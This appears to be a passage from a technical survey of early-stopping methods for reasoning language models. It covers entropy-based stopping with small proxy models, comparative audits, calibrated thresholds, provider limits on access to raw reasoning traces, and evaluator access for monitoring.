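Wang and colleagues also compared EAT with two other ways to decide when a model has finished. One is the confidence score introduced earlier, from *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026). For the comparison, the model wrote five tokens of a trial answer, choosing the most probable token each time. On a few MATH-500 questions, both signals levelled off when Pass@1 did, though the confidence score was slightly noisier. The plots give no reason to think EAT is a much better signal, but EAT needs only one reading, while the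 confidence score requires the model to generate several tokens.

The other method is to sample $K$ answers after each paragraph and count how many are different. This needs no probabilities, but it is unreliable when $K$ is small. Suppose a target gives the correct answer 80 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. Two samples will agree 68 percent of the time, making the reasoning appear settled, while sixteen samples will all agree only about 3 percent of the time. In the test on MATH-500 with the 8B model, the method stopped too early when $K$ was small and worked well only with 16 samples or more. Sampling that many answers used so many tokens that stopping early no longer made sense as a way to save tokens. Even a single sampled answer took more than 50 times as long as an EAT reading.

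EAT takes this little computation partly because the program keeps the intermediate results from text it has already processed. When the target supplies its own entropy, a reading takes about as much computation as generating one extra token, and took under 0.1 seconds with 8,000 tokens of context. Wang and colleagues added one token to the total for every reading and still found a saving. A separate proxy cannot reuse the target's stored results, so it has to process the whole trace once, as the text arrives. For a 1.5B proxy and a 70B target, this should still add only a few percent to the target's computation, since the work per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

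### Which settings matter

The researchers varied $\alpha$ on MATH-500 for all three targets and compared the areas under the accuracy-versus-tokens curves. Values of about 0.1 to 0.2 worked well for most combinations. At 0.01, the averages covered so many old readings that the rule stopped reasoning late and lost efficiency.

Wang and colleagues checked at paragraph breaks mostly for convenience, because Pass@1 was available there. Some models might write their reasoning as one unbroken block, so they also took readings every 50, 100 and 200 tokens. The pattern stayed the same and became smoother with wider spacing. They could not calculate savings for these schedules because the readings did not line up with the points where they had sampled answers. Wider spacing would also lengthen the delay. At 200 tokens per check, the 26 checks in the earlier calculation would take 5,200 tokens.

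The words "Final answer:" made a larger difference for the 1.5B proxy, which needed them on traces from both the 8B and 70B targets. Newer models also did slightly better with them. The proxy can process these few tokens in parallel, so there is little reason to leave them out. But their effect shows that the signal's quality depends on how a particular proxy tends to begin an answer, so an outsider should test a new proxy on questions with known answers before relying on it.

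### Where the method fails

On the full GPQA-Diamond set, EAT showed no gain over fixed budgets. It produced savings only when the researchers limited the set to questions on which the target's Pass@1 ended above 0.8. The 8B model got roughly half of the multiple-choice questions right at best, and only about a quarter of the open-ended ones.

An operator cannot apply this filter, because it requires the answer key and the full trace, which the operator hopes to cut short. The filtered result shows that EAT can save tokens on science questions that the target will solve, but not how to identify those questions in advance.

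The target never solved many of the excluded questions, and it used its whole budget on them because the entropy never stabilised. Such questions can cancel the savings. Suppose that in the earlier example the entropy stabilises on only 50 of the 100 questions, and the other 50 run to a limit of 10,000 tokens. EAT uses 250,000 tokens on the first group and 500,000 on the second, a total of 750,000. A fixed budget of 7,000 tokens per question gets the same questions right using 700,000. Wang and colleagues themselves say that a simple fixed budget is preferable for questions the target never solves.

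On the MATH-500 problems that the 8B model failed to solve within 10,000 tokens, its sampled answers also remained scattered and its entropy stayed high. The researchers point out that the model might have solved some of these with more reasoning, so whether to give up depends on how much risk the user will accept.

*Conformal Thinking* adds a second threshold for giving up, which ends the reasoning if the model's confidence falls behind a rising schedule. Setting the two thresholds requires a chosen error rate and a validation set with known answers. The original EAT rule uses neither, and *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes such heuristic triggers for offering no formal guarantees.

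On other GPQA questions, mentioned in the first section, accuracy fell as the reasoning went on, and the entropy stabilised too late or not at all. Wang and colleagues found no obvious relation between the entropy and the best stopping point on these questions. This limits the method even for its intended purpose, because a drop in entropy can show that the model is converging on an answer but not that it is abandoning a better one.

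The method met a different limit on tool calls, where the model has to choose a function and fill in its inputs, for example to look up the weather for a given city and date. The researchers took single-turn questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, added functions from five other questions as distractors, and measured the entropy after an opening square bracket, the character that should begin a call. They saw some relation between stable entropy and correct calls. But the 8B model usually produced the right call very early, and most of its errors were in formatting, such as a date without quotation marks. Further reasoning sometimes corrected these errors and sometimes made them worse. Wang and colleagues could not claim any gain in efficiency, and suggested that users turn off reasoning for such tasks.

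They also expect early stopping to become less useful if developers train models to end their own reasoning once it stops helping. EAT might then serve mainly as a diagnostic.

### Models with a common teacher

The most striking result, using a 1.5B model to stop a 70B one, has a weakness as evidence about closed models. DeepSeek made both models by distillation, training them on text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The proxy had therefore learned from the same kind of traces as the target, with similar ways of checking a step and announcing a result.

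The other pairs of open models also had something in common. In the table, "base family" means the model series the developers started from before reasoning training.

| Target | Proxy | Teacher | Base family |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek 1.5B | Two versions of R1 | Both Qwen |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B | DeepSeek 1.5B | Both R1 | Llama and Qwen |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B | DeepSeek 8B | Two versions of R1 | Llama and Qwen |
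| Qwen 4B | DeepSeek 1.5B | Not shared | Both Qwen |
| Qwen 4B | DeepSeek 8B | Not shared | Both Qwen |

Every pair shares either a base family or a teacher, if different versions of R1 count as the same teacher. The Llama pairs show that a proxy can work on a target from another base family, and the Qwen 4B pairs show that it can work without a common teacher. No pair shows that a proxy works when both the base family and the teacher differ, which is usually the case when monitoring a closed model from another company.

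It is unclear how much the shared training helped. Zeng and colleagues found that training a small model on a target's text made its probabilities much more useful for detecting machine-written text, which suggests that shared training could help a great deal. But their small model also did well on text from models it had not trained on. By analogy, a proxy may need only general experience of reasoning traces, not experience of one teacher's style. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare proxies of the same size and ability that differ only in their teacher. The only pairing in the paper without a known common origin had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as the target and the Qwen 4B model as the proxy, and that trial was small.

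## Audits of early stopping

EAT stops a model once its answer appears to have settled. Whether it is safe to stop then does not depend on which model computes the signal, so experiments where a model monitors itself are also relevant to proxies. If answers that appeared settled often changed later, even a proxy that matched the target perfectly would stop it at the wrong point.

### Ten stopping rules on the same traces

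*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten early-stopping methods on five open models and eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code and factual questions. It recorded full traces and replayed them, so all ten methods received the same text. Each method's token count included its reasoning, its final answer and any trial answers it needed to decide whether to stop.

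The audit classifies EAT but does not include it among the ten methods tested. It also covers only models that monitor themselves, so it includes no proxies. Of the ten methods, the most similar to EAT is EntroCut, which also relies on entropy.

For an upper reference, they built a hindsight "oracle". They tried twelve token budgets per question, from 512 to 32,768, and used the answer key to pick the smallest one that gave a correct answer. Their efficiency score, TITE, compares each method with this oracle:

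1. Set 1,000 accuracy targets, evenly spaced from the model's accuracy without reasoning up to the oracle's.
2. For each target, find the lowest limit on tokens per question within which the method answers enough questions correctly. Do the same for the oracle.
3. Divide the oracle's limit by the method's, with a maximum of 1. Score zero if the method never reaches the target.
4. Average the 1,000 results.

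The table gives accuracy in percent with full reasoning and then with EntroCut, followed by EntroCut's TITE in brackets.

| Model | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.4 → 57.4 (0.333) | 41.5 → 39.7 (0.297) | 55.9 → 55.6 (0.144) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4 → 77.3 (0.380) | 51.0 → 47.8 (0.098) | 61.1 → 59.5 (0.096) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2 → 70.0 (0.269) | 42.4 → 32.3 (0.046) | 56.9 → 45.9 (0.000) |
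| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1 → 74.1 (0.207) | 53.0 → 38.5 (0.015) | 63.5 → 58.5 (0.004) |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.6 → 71.4 (0.382) | 38.2 → 26.7 (0.025) | 54.0 → 56.3 (0.114) |

EntroCut lost 3 to 10 percentage points on mathematics and science. DEER, the confidence-based method that EAT used for comparison, lost 3 to 12. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4 percent without reasoning. With EntroCut, it used more tokens and scored lower, but R1-Qwen3-8B gained two points from stopping early. No method was consistently best, and the highest TITE was 0.468.

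One method, Statistical Early Exit, kept accuracy close to that of full reasoning but saved few tokens. It appears to come from *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, which counts phrases such as "cannot determine" to stop models from reasoning too long on ambiguous or badly posed questions. Most benchmark questions are well posed, so this rule should seldom trigger.

Code is hard for these methods partly because programs tend to begin alike. In one example, the first 20 tokens of two solutions contained only imports and function declarations, so Nguyen and colleagues allowed trial answers of 100 tokens for code. EAT would probably do badly on code because it measures only the first token of the answer.

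Lucky guesses raise the oracle's accuracy and make it a harder standard to match, because it gets up to twelve attempts at each question and one of the two factual benchmarks has only two possible answers. This may explain some of the very low TITE scores on factual questions, but not the losses against full reasoning.

### Correct answers that later turn wrong

A model can reach the right answer and later give a wrong one, which makes a stopping rule harder to design. For each correct answer that one method obtained, Nguyen and colleagues checked the answers that other methods obtained later in the same trace. With gpt-oss-20b, fewer than 4 percent of the later answers were wrong on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, but 13.3 percent were wrong on graduate-level science and 9.7 percent on code. With R1-Qwen3-8B, the rate reached 20.6 percent on one of the factual benchmarks.

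These rates include ordinary sampling noise. If a model has a steady 90 percent chance of answering correctly, 10 percent of its later answers will be wrong even though its reasoning never got worse. To separate the two effects, the researchers cut traces at random points and sampled eight answers at each. They then found the best-fitting accuracy curve that never falls and simulated the drops that chance alone would produce under that curve. The real drops were larger than the simulated ones by 1.17 percentage points on average, and by 3.56 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. So further reasoning does sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but the average effect is small. In one TruthfulQA trace, the model first accepted both correct options, then dropped one after thinking of a possible exception for trade secrets, and its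 accuracy never recovered.

For most methods, the commonest failure was to stop before the model had reached a reliable answer.

The researchers annotated 40 traces with help from GPT-6 Astra. In traces where the target's sampled answers kept switching between right and wrong, about 40 percent of the switches they examined involved no change in the answer written in the reasoning. This finding matters more for proxies, because a proxy that follows the text would probably show steadily low entropy through such a passage while the target's sampled answers kept changing. This resembles the theoretical case in which the trace omits the target's uncertainty.

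### Reasoning after a forced stop

Adding the end-of-thinking marker does not guarantee that the model stops thinking. Nguyen and colleagues searched the final answers for new thinking markers and for words such as "wait" and "hmm". They found such markers or words in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early stops and in about a fifth of Gemma's, but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. The word search can produce false positives, since a word such as "actually" may appear in an ordinary answer, and many of the cases were counted only because of such words.

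Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour with a different method. After a forced marker, a model may continue reasoning until it writes a second marker of its own, and this extra reasoning gets longer as the early stop saves more reasoning tokens. A longer answer therefore offsets some of the apparent saving, so a fair comparison has to count the answer's tokens too.

Forcing a short answer saves tokens but can reduce accuracy. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, tested two distilled DeepSeek models on grade-school mathematics. Both models end their reasoning after fewer than 200 tokens on these problems, then work out the solution in the answer itself. A short forced answer was less accurate than the full response, by 6 points for one model and 13 for the other.

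### Correct answers with thin justification

An early stop can also leave a correct answer with little reasoning to support it. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score how well the remaining reasoning justified the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. They tested four early-stopping methods on four models and four benchmarks. Among correct answers, the average score was lower than with full reasoning in 63 of the 64 comparisons. With EntroCut, for example, gpt-oss-20b's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.9 on graduate-level science, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 93.7 to 66.9 on TruthfulQA.

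Some loss is expected because a shorter text has less room for an argument. Full reasoning was not always sound either, and the judge found that it contradicted the final answer in 49 percent of its low-scoring outputs. But anyone checking an answer or looking for misconduct has only the remaining text to examine, and stopping early may remove the steps they need even when it preserves accuracy.

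### One threshold or a learned rule

Dong, Qin and Shah asked when a single signal is enough to decide where to stop. They compared rules based on entropy, confidence or the stability of the answer with a learned rule called LearnStop. At each of several checkpoints, the target writes a short trial answer, and a logistic regression uses eight measurements to predict the chance that the answer is correct. These include the answer's probability and entropy, how long the same answer has lasted and how often the target backtracks. LearnStop stops the reasoning when the predicted chance passes a threshold.

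Dong and colleagues gave every stopping rule the same limit on lost answers, which are those the model would have got right with full reasoning but got wrong because it was stopped early. With the limit at 15 percent of questions, LearnStop saved 34 to 51 percent of tokens on mathematics with two Qwen3 models, 3 to 21 percentage points more than the best single signal. On 9 to 14 percent of the grade-school problems, the answer switched repeatedly between right and wrong, and a wrong answer could look stable for a while. Combining signals helped to catch such cases.

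On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, a single threshold on confidence or entropy saved 3 to 4 points more than LearnStop. The Qwen3 models could already answer 44 to 53 percent of the questions correctly without any reasoning, and confidence alone could identify those questions.

On a set of 90 AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, no rule that saved a useful amount could meet the standard of proof. To certify a rule, Dong and colleagues measured its rate of lost answers on $n$ calibration questions and added a safety margin of

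$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 20 candidates, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and 80 questions, the margin is 0.19. This exceeds the limit of 0.15 even if the rule loses no answers at all. With 400 questions it is only 0.09. A revised version of the paper uses a tighter statistical test, and LearnStop then passed on GPQA-Diamond at a stricter limit of 5 percent, saving 11 and 19 percent with the two Qwen3 models. The obstacle there had been the small sample and a loose test rather than the science questions themselves.

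The revised version also adds a simple baseline, a single token budget for all questions that meets the same 5 percent limit. In most settings, this budget saved more than the single-signal rules. A signal that occasionally indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a cautious threshold to stay within the limit, which ends reasoning early on few questions. LearnStop saved 10 to 17 points more than the budget on mathematics with Qwen3 but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro.

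This should lower expectations for EAT, whose savings came from thresholds plotted after the results were known. The July version of the study included an "EAT-style" rule. On grade-school mathematics with the larger Qwen3 model, it beat fixed budgets by at most 1.5 points of accuracy with equal compute, compared with 15.7 for LearnStop. But the test had only ten checkpoints, and EAT's published rule requires at least 20 readings at its usual settings, so the result is weak evidence about EAT itself.

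The revision also changed LearnStop's training target. The classifier now predicts whether stopping is safe, rather than whether the current answer is correct. Stopping counts as safe even at a wrong answer if full reasoning would also have failed. On mathematics with Qwen3, this saved 4 to 10 points more than training on correctness. Because a rule trained this way can be right to stop at a wrong answer, stopping is not evidence that the answer is correct.

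None of these thresholds transfers safely to new tasks. When Dong and colleagues applied certified LearnStop rules to a different task with the same model, lost answers exceeded the 5 percent limit in 18 of 44 cases. One rule from grade-school mathematics lost the answers to 21.6 percent of harder problems. Recalibration brought the risk back under the limit, but it requires at least 59 labelled questions from the new task, because $0.95^n$ first drops below 0.05 at $n = 59$.

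### The cost of repeated calls

Most of the savings above depend on the server keeping the intermediate results from the reasoning, so that it can branch off, write a trial answer, discard the branch and resume. An outsider using an ordinary API has to send the whole reasoning again for each trial answer. On grade-school mathematics with the smaller Qwen3 model, the same policy reduced token use by 32.2 percent with branching but increased it by 120.9 percent with repeated calls.

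The outsider has to resend the reasoning so far at each checkpoint, and the checkpoints are at 0, 128, 192, 256, 384, 512, 640, 768, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens. For a trace that reaches the last one, this adds up to 5,440 tokens, about three and a half times the length of the trace at that point. Repeated calls cost more than full reasoning in six of the ten settings Dong and colleagues calculated. The revised version of their paper accounts for providers charging less for input than for output. With input at a quarter of the output price, a single fixed budget still did better than LearnStop with frequent checks in every setting.

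A local proxy avoids most of this cost because it keeps its intermediate results and so processes the trace only once. In the example, the proxy processes 1,536 tokens of reasoning plus a few tokens per reading, and the target's provider charges nothing for this. The outsider may still have to send the shortened reasoning back to the target once to get an answer.

### Choosing an error rate and giving up on stalled questions

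An operator of such a proxy still needs a threshold. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues derive it from the highest error rate the user will accept. They measure each candidate threshold's error on labelled validation questions, add a correction for the small sample, and discard thresholds whose corrected error exceeds the limit. They then choose the remaining threshold that wastes the fewest reasoning steps. In tests on AIME problems with only 50 validation questions, the correction kept errors on new questions below the limit, which they had often exceeded without it. Of the signals they tested, which included EAT, none was the most efficient at every error rate.

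Here an error is any wrong answer at a confident stop, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong. This standard is stricter than that of Dong and colleagues, who count only lost answers, and it is closer to what a user who relies on the answer needs.

For stalled questions, the method's rising second threshold sets the lowest confidence at which the reasoning may continue. After $\omega$ tokens of a budget $B$, the threshold is

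$$\lambda_-(\omega) = l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega - sB)}}$$

where $l$ and $u$ are its lowest and highest values, $c$ sets how steeply it rises and $s$ sets when. Suppose that $B$ is 10,000, $l$ is 0, $u$ is 0.9, $c$ is 0.001 and $s$ is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A model stuck at a confidence of 0.3 would stop after about 4,300 tokens instead of 10,000.

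How many tokens early stopping saves depends on how many of the questions the model can solve. Wang and colleagues mixed problems that Qwen3-8B could solve within its budget with problems it could not. When three quarters were solvable, the ordinary confidence threshold provided most of the savings. When half or fewer were solvable, confidence never rose high enough to stop many of the traces, and adding the rising threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Most of the unsolvable questions ended at the rising threshold, so a stop there is also a sign that the answer is probably wrong. When calibrated on questions with short traces, the schedule was less reliable on questions that needed long ones.

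The same procedure could set a threshold for a proxy, although Wang and colleagues did not try this. The procedure works with any signal, so the outsider would not need to know how the scale of the proxy's entropy compares with the target's. They would need labelled questions and the target's answers from partial traces, but only to calibrate the threshold.

### Labelling the steps instead

An outsider who can read the trace may not need probabilities. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier to label each paragraph of reasoning with one of 13 types, such as recalling a definition or verifying a result. It found that models mostly restate the problem and recall definitions before they first reach the correct answer, then spend more of their steps on verification and final conclusions. In traces that ended correctly, the correct answer was available, on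 average, within the first third of the steps.

The program computes the stopping signal by dividing the number of restatements and recalled definitions so far by the total number of restatements, recalled definitions, verifications and conclusions. Six restatements and two verifications give a ratio of 0.75, and six more verifications lower it to 0.43. Because the count starts at the beginning of the trace, the ratio changes slowly once many steps have accumulated. After 60 restatements or recalled definitions, the ratio falls below 0.6 only when there are more than 40 verifications or conclusions.

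Belkhiter and colleagues report using 20 to 50 percent fewer tokens at comparable accuracy on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. On harder sets, including problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, accuracy fell faster as token savings increased, so they needed a more cautious threshold. They applied the stopping rule to finished traces, as in the EAT experiments. Their main baselines were an ideal stop based on the answer key and prompts that ask for shorter reasoning, so it remains unclear whether step labels work better than entropy.

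Labels are easier to interpret than an entropy value, because a person can check whether a paragraph labeled as verification actually verifies something. But a model can also verify a wrong answer and announce a conclusion, so the labels, like EAT, don't show whether the answer is correct. They also depend on the wording of the trace. Belkhiter and colleagues write that they left out closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 because these provide only summaries of their reasoning.

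## A trial on a closed model and the access it needed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, although Belkhiter and colleagues excluded it for returning only summaries. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), documentation for Amazon's cloud service, lists the model as returning its full thinking output and the later Claude 4 models as returning summaries. When Anthropic introduced visible thinking, it said the feature would make Claude's answers easier to understand and check. Claude 3.7 was the only closed target model in the EAT experiments.

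### Eight questions with a local proxy

Wang and colleagues sent Claude the first eight questions of AIME 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models. The reasoning came back as a stream of blocks of about five tokens. After every 20 blocks, or about 100 tokens, a local copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 processed the new text and computed EAT. The stopping rule was the one described earlier, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.001$. Claude and Qwen use different tokenizers, but this causes no difficulty because Qwen receives ordinary text and tokenizes it itself.

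The researchers counted a question as solved if Claude's final answer, after its full reasoning, was correct. On every solved question except question 7, the rule's stopping point came at least a minute before Claude finished. The researchers do not explain why question 7 differed. Their plots of the first three questions each show a saving of at least a minute.

The proxy added no waiting time because it worked while Claude was writing. Wang and colleagues timed the 4B model on an Nvidia L40S graphics card and found that a reading took far less time than the next chunk of text took to arrive. If Claude writes 50 tokens per second, a 100-token chunk takes two seconds to arrive. If a reading takes a tenth of a second, the proxy is busy 5 percent of the time, and Claude writes about five more tokens before the result is ready.

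The trial was small because each question cost $20 to $30. The expense came from checking the stopping points rather than finding them, since each check required the researchers to get an answer from Claude's partial reasoning. With the repeated calls described earlier, sending a request every 100 tokens of a 20,000-token trace would take 200 requests and about two million input tokens.

The trial shows that the parts work together. A small open model monitored a closed model from another company, with which it shares no known teacher or base family, and the small model's entropy settled well before the closed model finished. The tests on open models included no such pairing.

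But eight questions are too few to estimate well how often the rule would stop Claude too soon. With question 7 excluded, at most seven solved questions had an early stop. Even if all seven stops were harmless, a rule that stopped too early on 35 percent of questions would produce that result about 5 percent of the time ($0.65^7 = 0.049$). The researchers also sampled only one answer from Claude at each point, compared with 128 for the open models. One sample cannot distinguish an 80 percent chance of a correct answer from near certainty.

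The selection of questions probably also helped. AIME problems generally get harder from the first to the fifteenth, so Claude is more likely to reason longer than it needs to on the first eight. Restricting the result to solved questions requires the answer key, as it did on GPQA-Diamond, and the researchers report no comparison with a fixed budget. The contest took place in February 2025, and the number in the Qwen model's name dates it to July, so its training data may have included the problems and answers. In that case, its entropy could fall even if Claude's reasoning contributed little.

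Wang and colleagues consider the trial, together with their larger experiment on the 70B Llama model, sufficient evidence that EAT is compatible with black-box access. That seems right as a claim about feasibility, but an operator would need to test far more questions to choose a threshold for Claude or estimate the savings.

### Getting an answer from interrupted reasoning

An outsider who wants to stop a closed model early needs to see its reasoning while the model is still writing. A trace that arrives after the model has finished can still help find errors, but it comes too late to save any work by stopping the model.

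The outsider also needs a way to turn the unfinished reasoning into an answer. The obvious way is prefilling, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. The outsider would supply the partial reasoning, the closing marker and the words "Final answer:". According to Anthropic's current documentation page *Thinking*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefilled replies, and earlier models reject them while thinking is on.

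The outsider also cannot send the partial reasoning back as Claude's own thinking. Anthropic's server uses a signature on each block of thinking to verify that Claude produced it. When the text streams, the signature arrives only just before the block ends, so an outsider who interrupts the block never receives one.

Users can still paste the partial reasoning into a new message and ask for an immediate answer. But they cannot turn thinking off on several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the model may start reasoning again and use up the tokens that the early stop saved. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects requests for no reasoning. OpenAI lets users set a token limit, but if the model reaches it while reasoning, the response may contain no visible answer, and the user still pays for the tokens.

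The proxy could also write the answer from the partial trace. This requires nothing more from the provider and should work when the trace already contains the conclusion. Otherwise, the answer depends on the small model's ability, and the outsider usually pays for a large model to avoid relying on that.

Providers offer their own controls over reasoning length. Anthropic and OpenAI have effort settings, and Google has thinking levels for its Gemini 3 models. The user chooses a setting in advance, and the model decides how long to reason on each question. These settings may remove some overthinking, but they do not let an outsider apply a separate stopping rule.

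### What providers return now

Wang and colleagues described Claude 3.7 as the only closed model that exposed full reasoning through its interface. Anthropic has since listed it as deprecated, and the same experiment would not be possible with Anthropic's newer models. The table shows what three providers offer ordinary customers, according to their current documentation.

| Provider | Readable reasoning | When the customer gets it | Full reasoning |
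|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary | By default up to Claude 4.6, on request for newer models | Encrypted, in the signature |
| OpenAI | A summary | On request, sometimes only after the organisation verifies its identity | Hidden, with an encrypted copy in some modes |
| Google | A summary, in instalments if the response streams | On request | Encrypted, in a signature |

No display setting in Anthropic's interface returns the raw trace. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding a long signature but no text in the saved logs of a coding session, and concludes from the documentation that full output requires an enterprise agreement. Anthropic also warns that several of its newer models may refuse requests to write out their reasoning in the answer, and it has a separate refusal category for such requests, "reasoning extraction".

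The APIs for closed models do not always return even a summary of the reasoning. Google's *Gemini の思考* says developers should expect some blocks of thinking to lack one. On OpenAI's developer forum, a reply in the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* says o3 is expected to omit summaries under some conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. A monitor that depends on summaries would have gaps, perhaps most often when the model is acting as an agent.

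Anthropic says it summarises its models' reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI removes hidden reasoning from a conversation when, for example, the customer switches to another model family, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited what developers publish about their models' reasoning. They accept as legitimate the concerns that competitors could train on raw traces and that a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer omits.

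Fine-tuning a proxy on the target's traces should make the proxy's probabilities more like the target's, but a competitor would copy the target's reasoning in the same way. A provider cannot easily release the traces for monitoring and prevent competitors from training on them.

Token probabilities have also been hard to get for reasoning models. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service, from the period of o3 and o4-mini, lists log-probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support. Even if a provider returned them for the visible answer, they would show how certain the model was after it finished reasoning, not how certain it was halfway through.

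Open-weight models do not have these restrictions. In another OpenAI forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer asks about an interface field for raw reasoning text and learns that the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have also published the weights of reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone with enough hardware to run these models can read their complete traces and compute every probability directly, so a proxy is only a convenience. Customers who use an open-weight model through a hosting service still depend on what the host returns.

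### How a summary changes the proxy's signal

Wang and colleagues tested EAT only on raw traces, so its behaviour on summaries is a matter of inference. The information argument from earlier gives an upper limit. Let $Z$ be the summary, and suppose that the summariser receives nothing from the target except the trace. Then

$$I(M;S\mid Q) \le I(M;Z\mid Q) \le I(M;T\mid Q)$$

where $M$ is still the target's internal state, $T$ the trace, $Q$ the question and $S$ the proxy's score. Summarising cannot add information about the target's state, but the loss may be small. A summary that keeps every intermediate result could preserve nearly everything EAT uses.

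Reading a summary instead of the full trace would change the timing of the readings. If the summary is a tenth as long, taking one reading per 100 tokens gives 100 readings for a 10,000-token trace but only ten for its summary. The EAT rule needs at least 20 readings, so it would never stop the model. Taking a reading every ten tokens of summary would restore the number, but only a few words would separate some neighbouring readings. The entropy could then stay steady simply because little text had been added, and the rule would treat that as settled reasoning.

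Equal amounts of summary may also cover unequal amounts of reasoning. On Claude 4.6 and earlier models, Anthropic makes the first few lines of the summary more detailed than the rest. It bills for the full number of thinking tokens, not the number in the summary. An outsider could compare the two counts afterwards to estimate the average compression, but could not use them to tell which part of the trace a particular sentence came from.

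Steps missing from a summary can make the outsider stop the target too late or too early. In the remainder problem, a summary might mention that the target reduced the exponent and calculated the remainder, but omit the result. The proxy's entropy would then be 1.09, as in the earlier case of an omitted conclusion, even if the raw trace had stated the answer. The outsider would stop the target late or not at all. Alternatively, the summary might give the answer as 9 but omit several paragraphs in which the target alternated between 9 and 5. The proxy's entropy would then be low, and the outsider might stop the target before it had settled on an answer.

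The documentation includes two summaries that a proxy could follow. Anthropic's example, on the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, keeps all three divisions and the result, 21. OpenAI's example, on the capital of France, names Paris, although much of it concerns the style of the reply. Both questions are much easier than the ones that produce long traces, so the examples show little about what a summariser omits when it condenses thousands of tokens.

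A summary also replaces the target's wording, and at Anthropic a different model writes it. EAT should still work after some rewording, because it measures the proxy's uncertainty about the answer, not about the words of the trace. Other statistics depend more on the original text. Cross-entropy over a summary measures how predictable the summariser's writing is, and fine-tuning the proxy on summaries would fit it to the summariser. Counts of words such as "wait" would depend on whether the summariser keeps them. The final answer still comes from the target, so a second model can score the answer's tokens even without the trace.

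The summariser may also change without notice. In its documentation for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that its summarisation was subject to change. If it changes, a threshold set on labelled questions could stop working even though the target is the same. Researchers could measure most of these effects by having another model summarise an open target's saved traces and replaying the stopping rule on the summaries. This would show how much compression EAT can tolerate, although it would not reproduce a provider's own summariser.

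### Evaluators with deeper access

Companies give some outside evaluators more access than they give customers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

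Anthropic extended this in October 2026, when it announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, it shows the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic also lists SecureBio and Accenture among its evaluators.

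OpenAI writes that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 it coordinated outside tests of abilities such as scheming and offensive cybersecurity. In its open-ended tests, outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular ability.

Proxy methods were designed for evaluators who have raw traces but no token probabilities. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified third parties API access to raw, unsummarised traces, which would be enough to run a proxy on finished reasoning. They also note that Google DeepMind has said it may share raw traces when this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. An evaluator with wider internal access might be able to have EAT computed on the target model itself. A proxy would then be useful mainly as a check that does not rely on the company's own measurements.

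Publishing the result would be harder. A proxy's error rate depends on the traces, the questions and the threshold, and a company may consider some of these confidential. If the company withheld the traces, readers could not rerun the proxy to check the evaluator's published conclusion.

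## Tests of finding wrong answers with a second model's probabilities

Monitoring for errors is harder than deciding when to stop, because the monitor must score wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In early tests in 2023, researchers used probabilities from Meta's open Llama models to try to find wrong answers from GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which did not return probabilities of their own. This worked to some extent on multiple-choice questions and much less well on free text.

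### Llama 2's confidence in place of GPT-4's

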